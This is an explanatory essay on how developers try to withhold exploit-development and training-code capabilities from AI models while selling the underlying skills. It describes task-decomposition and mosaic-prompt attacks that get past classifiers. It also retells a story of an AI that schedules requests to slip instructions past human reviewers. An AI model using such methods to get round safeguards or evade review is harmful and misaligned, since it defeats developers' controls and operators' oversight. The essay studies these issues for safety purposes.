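# Withholding one engineering capability from an AI model that keeps the skills it is built from

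## What it means to withhold one engineering capability and keep the rest

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose language model that it sells for programming, office work and research. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", which include finding and attacking weaknesses in software. The model still improved substantially on those tasks, which Anthropic attributes to its "becoming more generally capable".

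The developer wants to sell a model that writes, debugs and plans software well, while keeping one use of those skills away from customers or out of the model altogether. The *withheld capability* is the named ability that the developer intends users or the model not to have. A *subskill* is a smaller ability that a larger one draws on, such as reading unfamiliar code or tracking down the cause of a crash. *Composition* means combining subskills, or the outputs of separate requests, into a larger capability. The difficulty is that the developer still sells the subskills that the withheld capability draws on.

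An ability can be both a capability in its own right and a part of a larger one. Debugging is a subskill of attacking software, but it also draws on reading code, guessing at causes and testing the guesses. The developer names the capability to withhold and decides what it includes, but the model's internals may not be divided in the same way.

### From a bug to an exploit

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. An *exploit* is working code that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should prevent, such as running an attacker's program. An *exploit primitive* is an intermediate ability that an attacker gains from a vulnerability and uses to build the full exploit.

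Exploit development has a harmless parallel in ordinary debugging. A programmer investigates why a library's catalogue program sometimes crashes and finds that it happens whenever a book's title runs past eighty characters. That is the flaw, and most debugging ends with fixing it. Suppose she continues out of curiosity and notices that the eighty-first character always lands in the shelf number field. She can now set the shelf number by typing a long title, although the title screen has no option for this. This small, dependable power corresponds to a primitive. She then finds another quirk that makes the program save a record early, and she combines the two to move a book to a different shelf using a screen that should only change titles. The complete trick corresponds to an exploit. At every stage she used the skills of a good debugger: reproducing the fault, varying one thing at a time,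 and working out where the data goes.

Security researchers care a lot about how far along this path a model gets. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept, meaning code that triggers a bug, shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug. These Anthropic researchers were most concerned that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company kept from general release in spring 2026, could turn vulnerabilities into primitives and combine the primitives into complete attacks. Exploit development is therefore largely composition, so it is hard to withhold from a model that is good at putting parts together.

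### Two running cases

Exploit development is the main example in what follows. It draws on reading unfamiliar code, reproducing crashes and narrowing down their causes, understanding how a program lays out its memory, seeing what a patch changed and why, writing small test programs, and pursuing a plan through many failed attempts. Programmers also use all of these skills in their daily work.

Developers' rules show the overlap. For Claude Fable 5, a stronger model that came out in June 2026, Anthropic published a list of uses its safeguards should block, including exploit development, and uses they should allow, including secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities, debugging, and taking malicious software apart to see how it works. Anthropic classes debugging as benign in general but prohibits debugging malware, which uses the same skill on a different kind of program and for a different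 purpose.

The other case is improving a model's own training code, the software that feeds data to the model, adjusts its internal numbers and spreads the work over many chips. A model that makes this code faster or better helps build its successor. Carried far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). With each model release, the company runs the same small-scale version of this work. It gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model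 rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. Fixing live incidents can involve similar trial and error. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated a single obscure debugging flag.

Like exploit development, this capability draws on reading unfamiliar code and debugging crashes. It also draws on measuring where a program spends its time, changing code without changing its results, and designing small experiments. Anthropic has restricted this capability in a product too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, which reports the models' tests and safeguards at release, describes safeguards against help with frontier model development. Examples include pipelines for the main phase of training, infrastructure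 for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. The company said it added these safeguards because it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable ones.

A finished exploit is often easier to recognise than a faster training loop, because the exploit takes control of something it should not control. The training loop looks much like any other faster program, so whoever decides what to withhold has to judge by the scale and subject of the project.

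### Ways to withhold

A developer can withhold a capability through training in two ways. The milder way is to leave the task out, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This may withhold less than it seems to. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, but it also lists public internet text among the training data. The public internet has many bug reports and security write-ups, so unless a developer filters them out, a model can read a great deal about exploitation without ever practising it. The stronger way is to train the capability down. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower those and spare the rest. The announcement doesn't describe the method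 or how well it worked.

A developer can instead leave the capability in the model and block requests to use it. The usual tool is a *classifier*, a separate model that reads requests, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) and blocks or reroutes prohibited ones. On Opus 5, a light detector screens the activations of all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a second language model, and their combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band the safety margin. It also acknowledges that a newly added classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as one would expect wherever prohibited and permitted work share subskills.

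Some safeguards at the point of use weaken an answer instead of refusing to give one. According to text that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the first version of Fable 5's restriction on AI development did this without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's activations. Fortune (2026) reported that after researchers complained, Anthropic switched to visibly handing requests over to a less capable model.

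The remaining option is to limit who gets access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards on, and gave Mythos 5, with relevant safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners. A developer can also use all of these methods together, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 when it left cyber tasks out of training, put classifiers on the product, and exempted verified security professionals from some of the blocks.

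### Ways to compose, and what stands in their way

The model may combine skills internally. As training improves its reading of code, its grasp of memory and its reasoning over many steps, it may one day be able to write an exploit on request, even though nobody taught it that task. Anthropic explains Opus 5's progress this way. Only changes to training directly affect this process, and leaving the task out is a weak one. It removes practice in combining the skills, but the developer keeps improving the skills themselves for paying customers. Training the capability down targets the combined skill, but the developer has to avoid damaging the closely related skill of debugging. Classifiers and access limits don't stop a capability from forming, but they matter once it exists.

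A model can also combine skills over time, by chaining steps within one long task as an *agent*. An agent works in a loop, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hours. The Opus 5 system card includes a test by the security firm Irregular that was designed around the difference between having individual skills and combining them in this way. The model has to sequence techniques across stages that depend on one another, choose between branches and recover from its own errors, rather than complete isolated technical tasks. A model that has each skill can still fail by losing track of what it was doing or planning itself into a dead end. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access.

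Keeping cyber tasks out of training probably does little against an agent of this sort, because developers also train planning and error recovery through long, ordinary coding jobs. Blocking is better suited to such an agent because the whole chain of steps is recorded in one session, so a classifier can use the earlier steps to judge the later ones. Anthropic weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards longer agentic tasks, reasoning that these can enable widespread abuse.

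Finally, a user can split a prohibited task into requests that each look acceptable, then combine the answers. This is called a *task-decomposition attack*. For example, someone barred from getting help with a large training system might ask in one conversation why a data loader stalls and in another how to make two computations overlap. Honest engineers routinely ask both questions. Restrictions on training do little to prevent this attack, because the user draws only on subskills that the developer meant to keep. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time would miss it, because each conversation is innocuous on its own. Detection would require a *stateful defence*, a safeguard that judges a series of requests together, and even that can't connect requests spread over several accounts or several companies' models. Access limits help only to the extent that the subskills are not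 generally available, and here they are what the developer sells.

A user who splits a task into parts still has to supply the plan and know which answers to trust. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards, similarly gives a lower score for capability gain when an expert still has to sort the good outputs from the bad. By the same reasoning, splitting a task helps novices the least.

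### Three standards for success

Whether a restriction has worked depends on what one asks of it. Three standards run through the rest of this account:

- *The capability is absent.* The model cannot do the task, even when capable testers switch off the safeguards and try hard to get it to.
- *The capability is weaker or later than it would have been.* The model does the task less well, or a model that can do it arrives later, than if the developer had not intervened.
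- *Its use is blocked.* The model could do the task, but the people whom the developer means to stop cannot get it to.

Different claims about withholding a capability need different evidence. A claim that the model lacks the capability needs tests with the safeguards off, and one clear success by the model refutes it. Anthropic itself reports that Opus 5 does not meet this standard for cyber tasks as a whole.

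Saying that withholding makes a capability weaker or delays it means comparing the model with one that may never have been built. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 remains well behind Mythos 5 at turning vulnerabilities into exploits. This is suggestive, but Mythos 5 is a different model, and a better comparison would be with a copy of Opus 5 that had also trained on cyber tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes only part of the gap to the avoided training and hints that the Mythos model's larger size explains some of the rest. Even a short delay can be useful. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, and defenders can patch a lot of software in that time.

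Testers have to attack a model's safeguards to find out whether its developer has blocked a capability. Capability scores can't show this, because developers commonly run those tests with the safeguards off. The effect of a block also depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have counted as serious. If the same jailbreak led a model to do exactly the same thing today, it would rate zero for capability gain, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

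A restriction can therefore fail the first standard and still meet the others. Anthropic clearly never intended Claude to lack the ability to write training code, since Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Showing that a Claude model can speed up a training run is not an objection to a restriction meant only for outsiders, but it would be a serious one if Anthropic had told the public that the model lacked the ability.

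## Theoretical arguments about whether safe parts make a safe whole

In the 1980s, computer security researchers found that safe parts could combine into an unsafe whole while they were designing machines to hold both secret and public information. Such a machine has high-level users, who may see the secrets, and low-level users, who may not. Goguen and Meseguer had proposed a security test called *noninterference*. A machine passes if low-level users see exactly the same thing when it is run again without anything the high-level users typed.

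*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that machines may pass a security test alone but fail it once they are connected. Engineers therefore can't always trust a whole network after checking one machine at a time.

### Two secure machines that leak when joined

*Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example. The machines in it can behave differently given the same inputs, so the example uses a version of the test that allows for this. Under that version, whatever a low-level user sees must be consistent with every possible series of secret inputs.

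Machine A receives and sends secret messages. At some point it sends a public signal, *stop*, and then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages so far, sent and received, was odd or even. The announcement doesn't reveal how many messages came in, because A can send an extra secret message at any time, so "odd" fits any number of incoming messages. Machine B works in the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

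The two machines are now connected so that each one's secret outputs go to the other and A's stop signal goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts, so the counts are equal if nobody outside sends a secret message. If A outputs "odd" and B outputs "even", a low-level user who sees both knows that somebody outside has sent one. The extra messages hid this while the machines were separate, but now both machines count them, so they cancel out when the user compares the two results.

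McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, offered a stricter property, *restrictiveness*. Brackin and colleagues prove that joining two restrictive machines always produces a restrictive machine. A restrictive machine must accept any input at any time. If two of its states differ only in their secrets, inputs that look the same to a low-level user must leave them differing only in their secrets, and any public output that can follow from one state must also be possible from the other. B is not restrictive because a secret message that arrives immediately before the stop signal changes what B will announce, and B has no time to send a covering message.

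Zakinthinos and Lee proved in the mid-1990s that noninterference, the weaker property, also survives joining when there is no feedback, meaning that information never flows back to a machine it came from. Someone who uses a language model's answer to write the next question creates feedback.

The closest match to restrictiveness for a model's answers is the property that no answer depends on the withheld capability. Two models that differed only in whether they could develop exploits would then answer every question alike. This property would survive joining, because a user who combined a thousand answers would have nothing that the less capable model couldn't have supplied. But ordinary debugging help already has this property, more or less, and a skilled user can build an exploit from that help. In McCullough's setting, the secret already exists and the danger is that it gets out, whereas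 an exploit may not exist until the user assembles it.

To rule that out, every answer would have to be useless for exploit development, and then the developer could not sell a good debugger. The milder property is still useful because it limits the user to the help that a model without the capability could give.

### Judging an answer by its meaning

Most developers who block a capability try to recognise prohibited answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask how well any filter could do this. Their filter passes a text $x$ unchanged if $x$ is in $P$, the set of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. A *syntactic* filter checks for patterns, such as words on a list. A *semantic* filter checks what the text means or, if it is a program, what it does. A ban on exploits has to be semantic because no list of words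 identifies them.

For programs, the paper draws on Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation. By the theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a program runs a calculation and erases a library's catalogue if the calculation ever finishes. A perfect detector of catalogue-erasing programs would have to determine whether the calculation finishes. Since the calculation could be anything, this would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

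Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the practical problem is hard too. The theorem concerns filters that never make a mistake in either direction. A developer can avoid the problem by using a filter that blocks every program it can't analyse, although this would also block some harmless programs and annoy some customers. Anthropic already accepts a little of this overblocking through the safety margin on its classifiers.

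The paper's other impossibility result covers texts of limited length, so it applies even when memory is finite. It assumes that a user can tell the model to encode its answer in a way the user can decode. An encoded prohibited answer is still prohibited, because the user can recover it. But for any prohibited text and any harmless one, some code turns the first into the second, so a soup recipe might be an encoded exploit. A filter that checks only the output, with no information about which codes the user knows, must therefore either block everything or allow everything.

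This is correct but less alarming than it sounds. A code that turned one particular exploit into one particular recipe would have to contain the exploit, so a user who had such a code would need no help. Real attackers have to use general-purpose codes and explain them to the model, and a filter on requests may notice the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues also leave out filters that read a model's internal activations, and they say this result doesn't cover filters that look at requests and answers together. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 start from activations, so this theorem doesn't apply to them, though they may fail for other reasons.

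The part of the paper that matters most for subskills needs no code at all. A complex text $w$ consists of simpler pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that puts them together:

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\})$$

In a task-decomposition attack, the user requests each piece in a separate conversation and supplies $S$, which the filter never sees. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests *mosaic prompts*. They credit Isaac Asimov with a much earlier version, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a person.

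Taken literally, the argument applies even to single letters, which make up every text and which no developer can ban. But a user who gets an exploit out of a model by asking for one letter at a time must already know the exploit. Glukhov and colleagues make this point themselves and contrast such requests with an extreme attack in which a model may give only two different replies. The user lets one reply stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks in separate conversations for each binary digit of a prohibited text that the model can write. At eight digits per character, a text of 2,000 characters takes 16,000 conversations, but the user gets a text they did not already know.

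In both cases every reply is harmless. The user supplies all the knowledge in the example with the letters, and the model supplies it in the one with the digits. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to measure how much the user has gained from the whole set of replies.

### Measuring leakage across answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose such a measure. An attacker wants the answer to a prohibited question $q$, and the correct answer is $a^*$. Before the attack, the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of $p(a^*\mid q)$. After collecting a set of replies $h$ from the model, the attacker gives it $p(a^*\mid h,q)$. The leakage is

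$$p(a^*\mid h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a^*\mid h,q)}{p(a^*\mid q)}$$

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. The factor in front gives little weight to gains that leave the attacker almost as ignorant as before. If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 1.98 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only about 0.02.

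To turn this into a safety guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues average over the replies the model might give, and add up the leakage over all answers that count as prohibited. Call the result for $k$ questions $I_k$. Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any single question below a limit $\varepsilon$, whatever the attacker asks and whichever starting beliefs the attacker has, out of the range the developer considers. Then

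$$I_k \;\le\; k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

where $D_j$ is the dependence that remains between the $j$-th reply and the earlier replies once the prohibited answer is fixed. If there is no such dependence, the limits simply add up. A limit of 0.05 per question allows a total leakage of up to 1 over twenty questions.

The extra term matters when replies that are harmless individually reveal something when combined. Suppose one reply is a string of random digits and another is a secret number with those digits added to it. Neither reply reveals the secret on its own, so $\varepsilon$ could be zero, but subtracting the first from the second does. The $D$ term accounts for all of that leakage. The random digits serve the same purpose as the covering messages between McCullough's machines and cancel out in the same way.

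The bound is a ceiling on the damage, so it doesn't prove that permitted answers will add up to a prohibited one. It does tell a developer what a limit on single answers can guarantee, which is less with every further question. (The same paper tests automated task splitting, which belongs with the other experiments of that sort.)

Limiting leakage also makes a model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues calculate by how much for a simple safeguard that gives the model's real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns something empty. To keep leakage within $\varepsilon$, $t$ must be at most $\varepsilon$ divided by the leakage of the worst possible single answer. If that answer leaks 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, then $t$ is at most 0.1. An honest user then gets a real answer at most one time in ten, so the service keeps no more than a tenth of its value on requests the safeguard applies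 to.

They also prove a bound for every safeguard that meets the limit. Let $U$ be the information an honest user can expect from a reply. Then

$$U \;\le\; \varepsilon + \inf_{q,\,p}\,\bigl(H + C\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the answer to the prohibited question were known. $C$ is how much information the reply gives an attacker in favour of permitted conclusions, and the infimum is the smallest value of the sum across all prohibited questions and attackers. If a programmer and an exploit developer want the same answer, such as why a long input overwrites a certain piece of memory, $H$ is close to zero. The programmer can then learn little more than $\varepsilon$, unless the reply also steers attackers towards permitted conclusions.

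This is the best formal statement of the difficulty with withholding a capability while selling its subskills. But the difficulty needn't trouble a developer much if the overlap is small, or if the developer is willing to answer certain questions badly. The theory is also about information, while exploit development is largely labor. An attacker who has a program's source code already has, in principle, all the information needed to find its flaws. The attacker wants a model to save weeks of effort, and a measure of beliefs captures that saving only indirectly.

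### Larger models and larger combinations

A model can also combine skills internally, without a user splitting a task into parts. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect larger models to do this more.

They picture a long list of skills and a much longer list of passages of text. Each passage is based on $k$ skills drawn at random, and a reader needs all of them to understand it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of comprehension questions it gets right on passages that need that skill. Its competence at a group of two or more skills is its score on passages that need every skill in the group.

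The theory relies on an observed regularity called a *scaling law*, not on an explanation of how training works. Part of a model's error in predicting text is unavoidable, since writers could often have chosen another word. The rest, called excess error, roughly halves when the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

The main step is to glue passages together in pairs and count the model as failing on a glued passage if it makes a mistake in either half. This roughly doubles a given model's failure rate. But if a model ten times larger has half the excess error, it fails on glued passages about as often as the smaller model fails on single ones. A glued passage needs $2k$ randomly drawn skills, which we can treat as $k$ random pairs. So the theory's guarantees for the smaller model on single skills also hold for the larger model on pairs of skills.

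For example, if the theory guarantees that a model scores at least 84% on at least four fifths of single skills, then a model ten times larger scores at least 84% on at least four fifths of pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for groups of four skills. Real models may do better than these lower limits.

The number of groups grows very fast. There are

$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000\cdot 999\cdot 998\cdot 997\cdot 996}{120} \approx 8.3\text{ trillion}$$

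ways to choose five skills out of 1,000. Testing one combination per second would take over 260,000 years. No body of training text covers more than a fraction of the combinations either, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them, as Arora and Goyal point out, must have become competent at many that it never saw. If so, leaving exploit development out of training is no guarantee that the model can't do it.

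That does not show that the model has the withheld capability. The guarantee covers most combinations of skills, and the one a developer withholds may be an exception. It applies only to groups no larger than the number of skills in a typical passage, and only to text like the training text. Arora and Goyal also can't predict how quickly a model improves within a specialised area, such as code. They measure understanding with multiple-choice questions, whereas an exploit developer has to produce a working exploit. Experiments on skill combination are better evidence of whether models combine skills in this way.

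The number of skill combinations is a problem mainly for someone who wants to certify that none of them is dangerous. A developer who withholds one named capability can test that capability directly, without testing the trillions of other combinations.

### Long chains of steps

A model that has all the subskills still has to use them one after another without a fatal mistake. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$.

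| Success per step | 4 steps | 16 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 2.8% | almost never |
| 95% | 81% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

Suppose a model's success rate on ordinary debugging steps rises from 80% to 95%, a modest-looking improvement that paying customers would welcome. On a task that requires sixteen such steps to all succeed, its success rate would rise from about 3% to 44%, assuming the steps are independent. A developer could therefore see steady progress on subskills, find almost no sign of the withheld capability when testing for it, and be surprised by the next model.

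The same arithmetic can favour the developer. If a model is 95% reliable on each of fifteen steps and training has reduced its success on the sixteenth from 95% to 50%, the whole chain succeeds 23% of the time instead of 44%. If the model can't do the sixteenth step at all, and there is no way round it, the chain never succeeds. So withholding one step could be enough, if the developer can find one that is necessary for exploit development but not for ordinary programming.

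Independence is a strong assumption, though, and agents often break it. If a model can tell when a step has failed and can try it up to three times, with each try independent and 80% likely to succeed, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time. Sixteen steps then succeed 88% of the time, slightly more often than with 99% reliability per step and no retries. The model can also restart the whole task. A chain with a 2.8% chance of success will succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts about 94% of the time. Retrying works better for exploit development, where a finished exploit is easy to recognise, than for research whose results take weeks to judge.

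Retries help less when mistakes have a common cause. A model that gets a program's memory management wrong will probably get it wrong on the third try too, and an undetected early mistake can ruin everything after it. Shared causes can also make chains more reliable than the table suggests. If a model handles every step on 80% of programs and no step on the rest, its average success per step is still 80%, but it completes all sixteen steps 80% of the time instead of 2.8%.

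Reliably chaining skills together may therefore itself be a scarce ability. While models are poor at it, a restriction can work even though every component skill is available. But developers also train models to do it for ordinary coding jobs, so the scarcity is unlikely to last.

### Rebuilding what training removed

A developer could actively train the capability away instead of just leaving it out. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues that a sufficiently general reasoner may rebuild what training removed. He makes this argument about deception, using an invented story.

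An AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it until internal checks cut off any thought that leads towards deceiving those people. The AI notices that long instructions bring long delays. This happens because the operators review the instructions, but the AI's reasoning keeps stalling when it tries to work this out, because thinking about the review is a step towards evading it.

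So the AI uses a method that has worked when it was stuck on other problems. It restates the situation abstractly, as a network of points and connections with a goal, and searches for a route. The route it finds is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first, which gets the instructions past the reviewers. The internal checks never fire because they have only ever worked on thoughts about people, and the AI is solving a puzzle about a network.

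Soares explains that deceptiveness isn't a property of single thoughts. In the story, misleading the operators really would help the AI reach its goal, and general reasoning is good at finding useful truths by many routes. Developers can train an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts with little loss of capability, but training it to stop looking at problems from another angle would severely weaken it. He adds that early success would prove little, since a less capable system hasn't yet learned the more abstract ways of reaching the same conclusion.

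Much of this also applies to exploit development. In the library's catalogue program, a long title can change a book's shelf number. A model trained to avoid anything that looks like security work might still find this trick if a user asked, as a puzzle, how to move a book using only the title screen. The model needs no goal of its own, because the user supplies one.

Soares calls his story fanciful and unlikely, and he offers no experiment. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI would get around its training in such an exotic way when a more mundane one should be easier to find, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question. He generally answers doubts about the details by saying that a different set of mental tools would have different holes, which is plausible but hard to test.

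The best reply questions the story's assumption that all of the AI's intelligence serves the laboratory task, while the ban on deception is just a set of reflexes. If training instead gave the AI a firm preference for not misleading people, it would use the same intelligence to keep to the ban. It would notice that its clever schedule happened to avoid a review, and drop the schedule. Nobody knows how to produce such a preference reliably, and deception takes so many forms that examples may not be enough to define it. But Soares's argument doesn't show that producing one is impossible.

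For a withheld capability, the equivalent is a model that recognises an exploit however it is disguised and declines to build it. Such a model has the capability, but the developer has blocked its use. It might recognise the exploit in the catalogue puzzle, but it would not recognise a task whose pieces arrive in separate conversations.

A later response to Soares, *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, describes a case in which organisms under pressure to replicate ended up misleading the person overseeing them. The successful fix was to watch for the specific bad outcome and stop it when it began. A developer could do something similar with exploits by running a model's code in isolation and checking whether it takes control of anything, but training code has no comparable event to watch for.

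Soares acknowledges two possible solutions. One is to understand the AI's thinking well enough to notice when harmless patterns start to combine into a harmful one, which he considers much harder than developers expect. The other is to change the world so that the AI would gain nothing from deception. The equivalent for exploit development is to fix software flaws before a model can exploit them. Training code has no equivalent remedy, because a faster training loop stays useful to whoever has it.

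## Training experiments on how models combine skills they already have

Arora and Goyal's theory gives a reason to expect larger models to combine skills that never appeared together in their training data, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a given model will combine a given set. Researchers can test this on a small scale by teaching a model some skills one at a time, keeping certain combinations out of its training, and then testing it on those combinations.

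Most of these experiments use either *fine-tuning* or *reinforcement learning*. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a small set of worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Developers use both methods on commercial models and, like the experimenters, choose which skills to train and whether to train them separately or together.

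### Combining skills in writing

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, asked small language models to write very short texts that displayed several skills at once, such as three skills in at most two sentences. GPT-4, a much stronger model, graded the texts and passed only those that showed every skill, kept to a given topic, stayed within the length limit and made sense.

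The researchers sorted 101 skills by type into a first group of 53 literary and rhetorical skills and a second group of 48 others, including logic and common sense. They then fine-tuned two models on about 14,000 texts that GPT-4 had written. Some texts showed one skill from either group, and the rest combined two or three skills from the first group. The models therefore saw the skills in the second group only one at a time.

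On combinations of three held-back skills, Llama 2's success rate rose from 4% to 37% and Mistral 7B's from 8% to 49%. On combinations of four, which were larger than any in the training texts, Llama 2's rate rose from 1% to 9% and Mistral 7B's from 1% to 26%.

These gains came mostly from the combined examples. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 only on texts with one skill, it became much better at single skills from the first group (87%, up from 52%) but no better at pairs of them (15%, down from 17%). Mistral became somewhat better at combining skills after training on single-skill texts. Zhao and colleagues suggest it may have been better at combining them to begin with.

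GPT-4 might have given higher grades to texts that resembled its own, so the researchers repeated part of the grading with Claude 3 Opus. Claude gave higher grades overall, but the pattern was the same. It is harder to rule out that the models could already combine these skills. Their training data from the internet would have included many examples of people using logic and common sense together, and fine-tuning may only have drawn out that ability.

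### Teaching text functions, then pairs of them

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by giving skills names that the model could not already have associated with them. They wrote 25 small functions that change a piece of text, with names like "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another doubles every letter. Starting from "book", removing and then doubling gives "bbookk", while doubling and then removing gives "bok". The model has to predict the result without running any code, so it must know what each function does and apply them in the right order.

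In the first stage, the researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the code of single functions and collected its correct predictions. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. Afterwards, the model had to remember what each function did.

For the second stage, the researchers divided the functions into two groups. They trained copies of the model on the first group with reinforcement learning and tested them on the second. One copy was trained on single functions, another on pairs, and a third on both. The only feedback was whether the final answer was right.

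The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, but less than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. If its only errors were independent mistakes on individual functions, it would have got about 81% of pairs and 73% of chains of three right. Most of its failures on these problems therefore came from combining functions it knew.

The copies that practised pairs did much better on longer chains, which they had never practised. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, but it was only a few percent on chains of five and lower still on chains of six.

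The researchers also used the same pairs for *rejection fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions. This improved accuracy on chains of three by less than one percentage point. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model needs both reinforcement learning and combined problems to learn to combine skills. Other studies support the need for combined problems better than the need for reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues' models learned from written examples without reinforcement learning, although a stronger model wrote the examples. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that worked examples taught a model to carry out sequences of operations well at the sizes it had trained on, and that reinforcement learning was better mainly on larger problems.

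Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice with text functions would help models with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. No model was trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning, but some had learned its basic skills through fine-tuning.

| What the model had learned | Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers |
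|---|---|
| Countdown basics and single text functions | about 17% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on single text functions | about 20% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs | about 35% |
| Single text functions and pairs, but no Countdown basics | complete failure |

Practice at combining one set of skills roughly doubled a model's success at combining another, which should worry a developer who hopes to withhold a capability by leaving it out of training. But the model needed to know the basics of the second task, and even then it solved only about 6% of puzzles with four numbers.

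### New skills or better use of old ones

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. Their main evidence comes from giving the original model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. As the number of attempts grows, the original model tends to catch up with the model trained by reinforcement learning. On this view, the training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally. Yuan and colleagues attribute this view to Yue and others.

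Yuan and colleagues saw the same thing on single functions and pairs. On chains of five, though, the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. They call this clear evidence of a new skill, which is too strong. If one model succeeds on 1% of attempts and another on 0.01%, the gap between their chances of succeeding at least once is about 1 point with one attempt and 62 points with a hundred, but almost zero with a hundred thousand. A widening gap may therefore only mean that the models were given too few attempts.

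The error analysis is more convincing. Before the model practiced on pairs, its usual mistake on chains of three was to ignore the chain, for example by working out only one function. After practicing on pairs, it never did this, and its most common mistake was to get an individual function wrong.

Whether the skill is new matters little to a developer trying to withhold a capability. A model that writes a working exploit once in ten thousand attempts is of little use to most attackers. If training raises the rate to once in a hundred, they can retry until an exploit works.

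How much reinforcement learning helps a model can depend on what the model can already do. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or either way. Half the puzzles suited each method, and all three versions scored about 80% on short ones. The researchers then trained each version on longer puzzles with reinforcement learning. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%. The version with both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle, and none of the three developed a new method.

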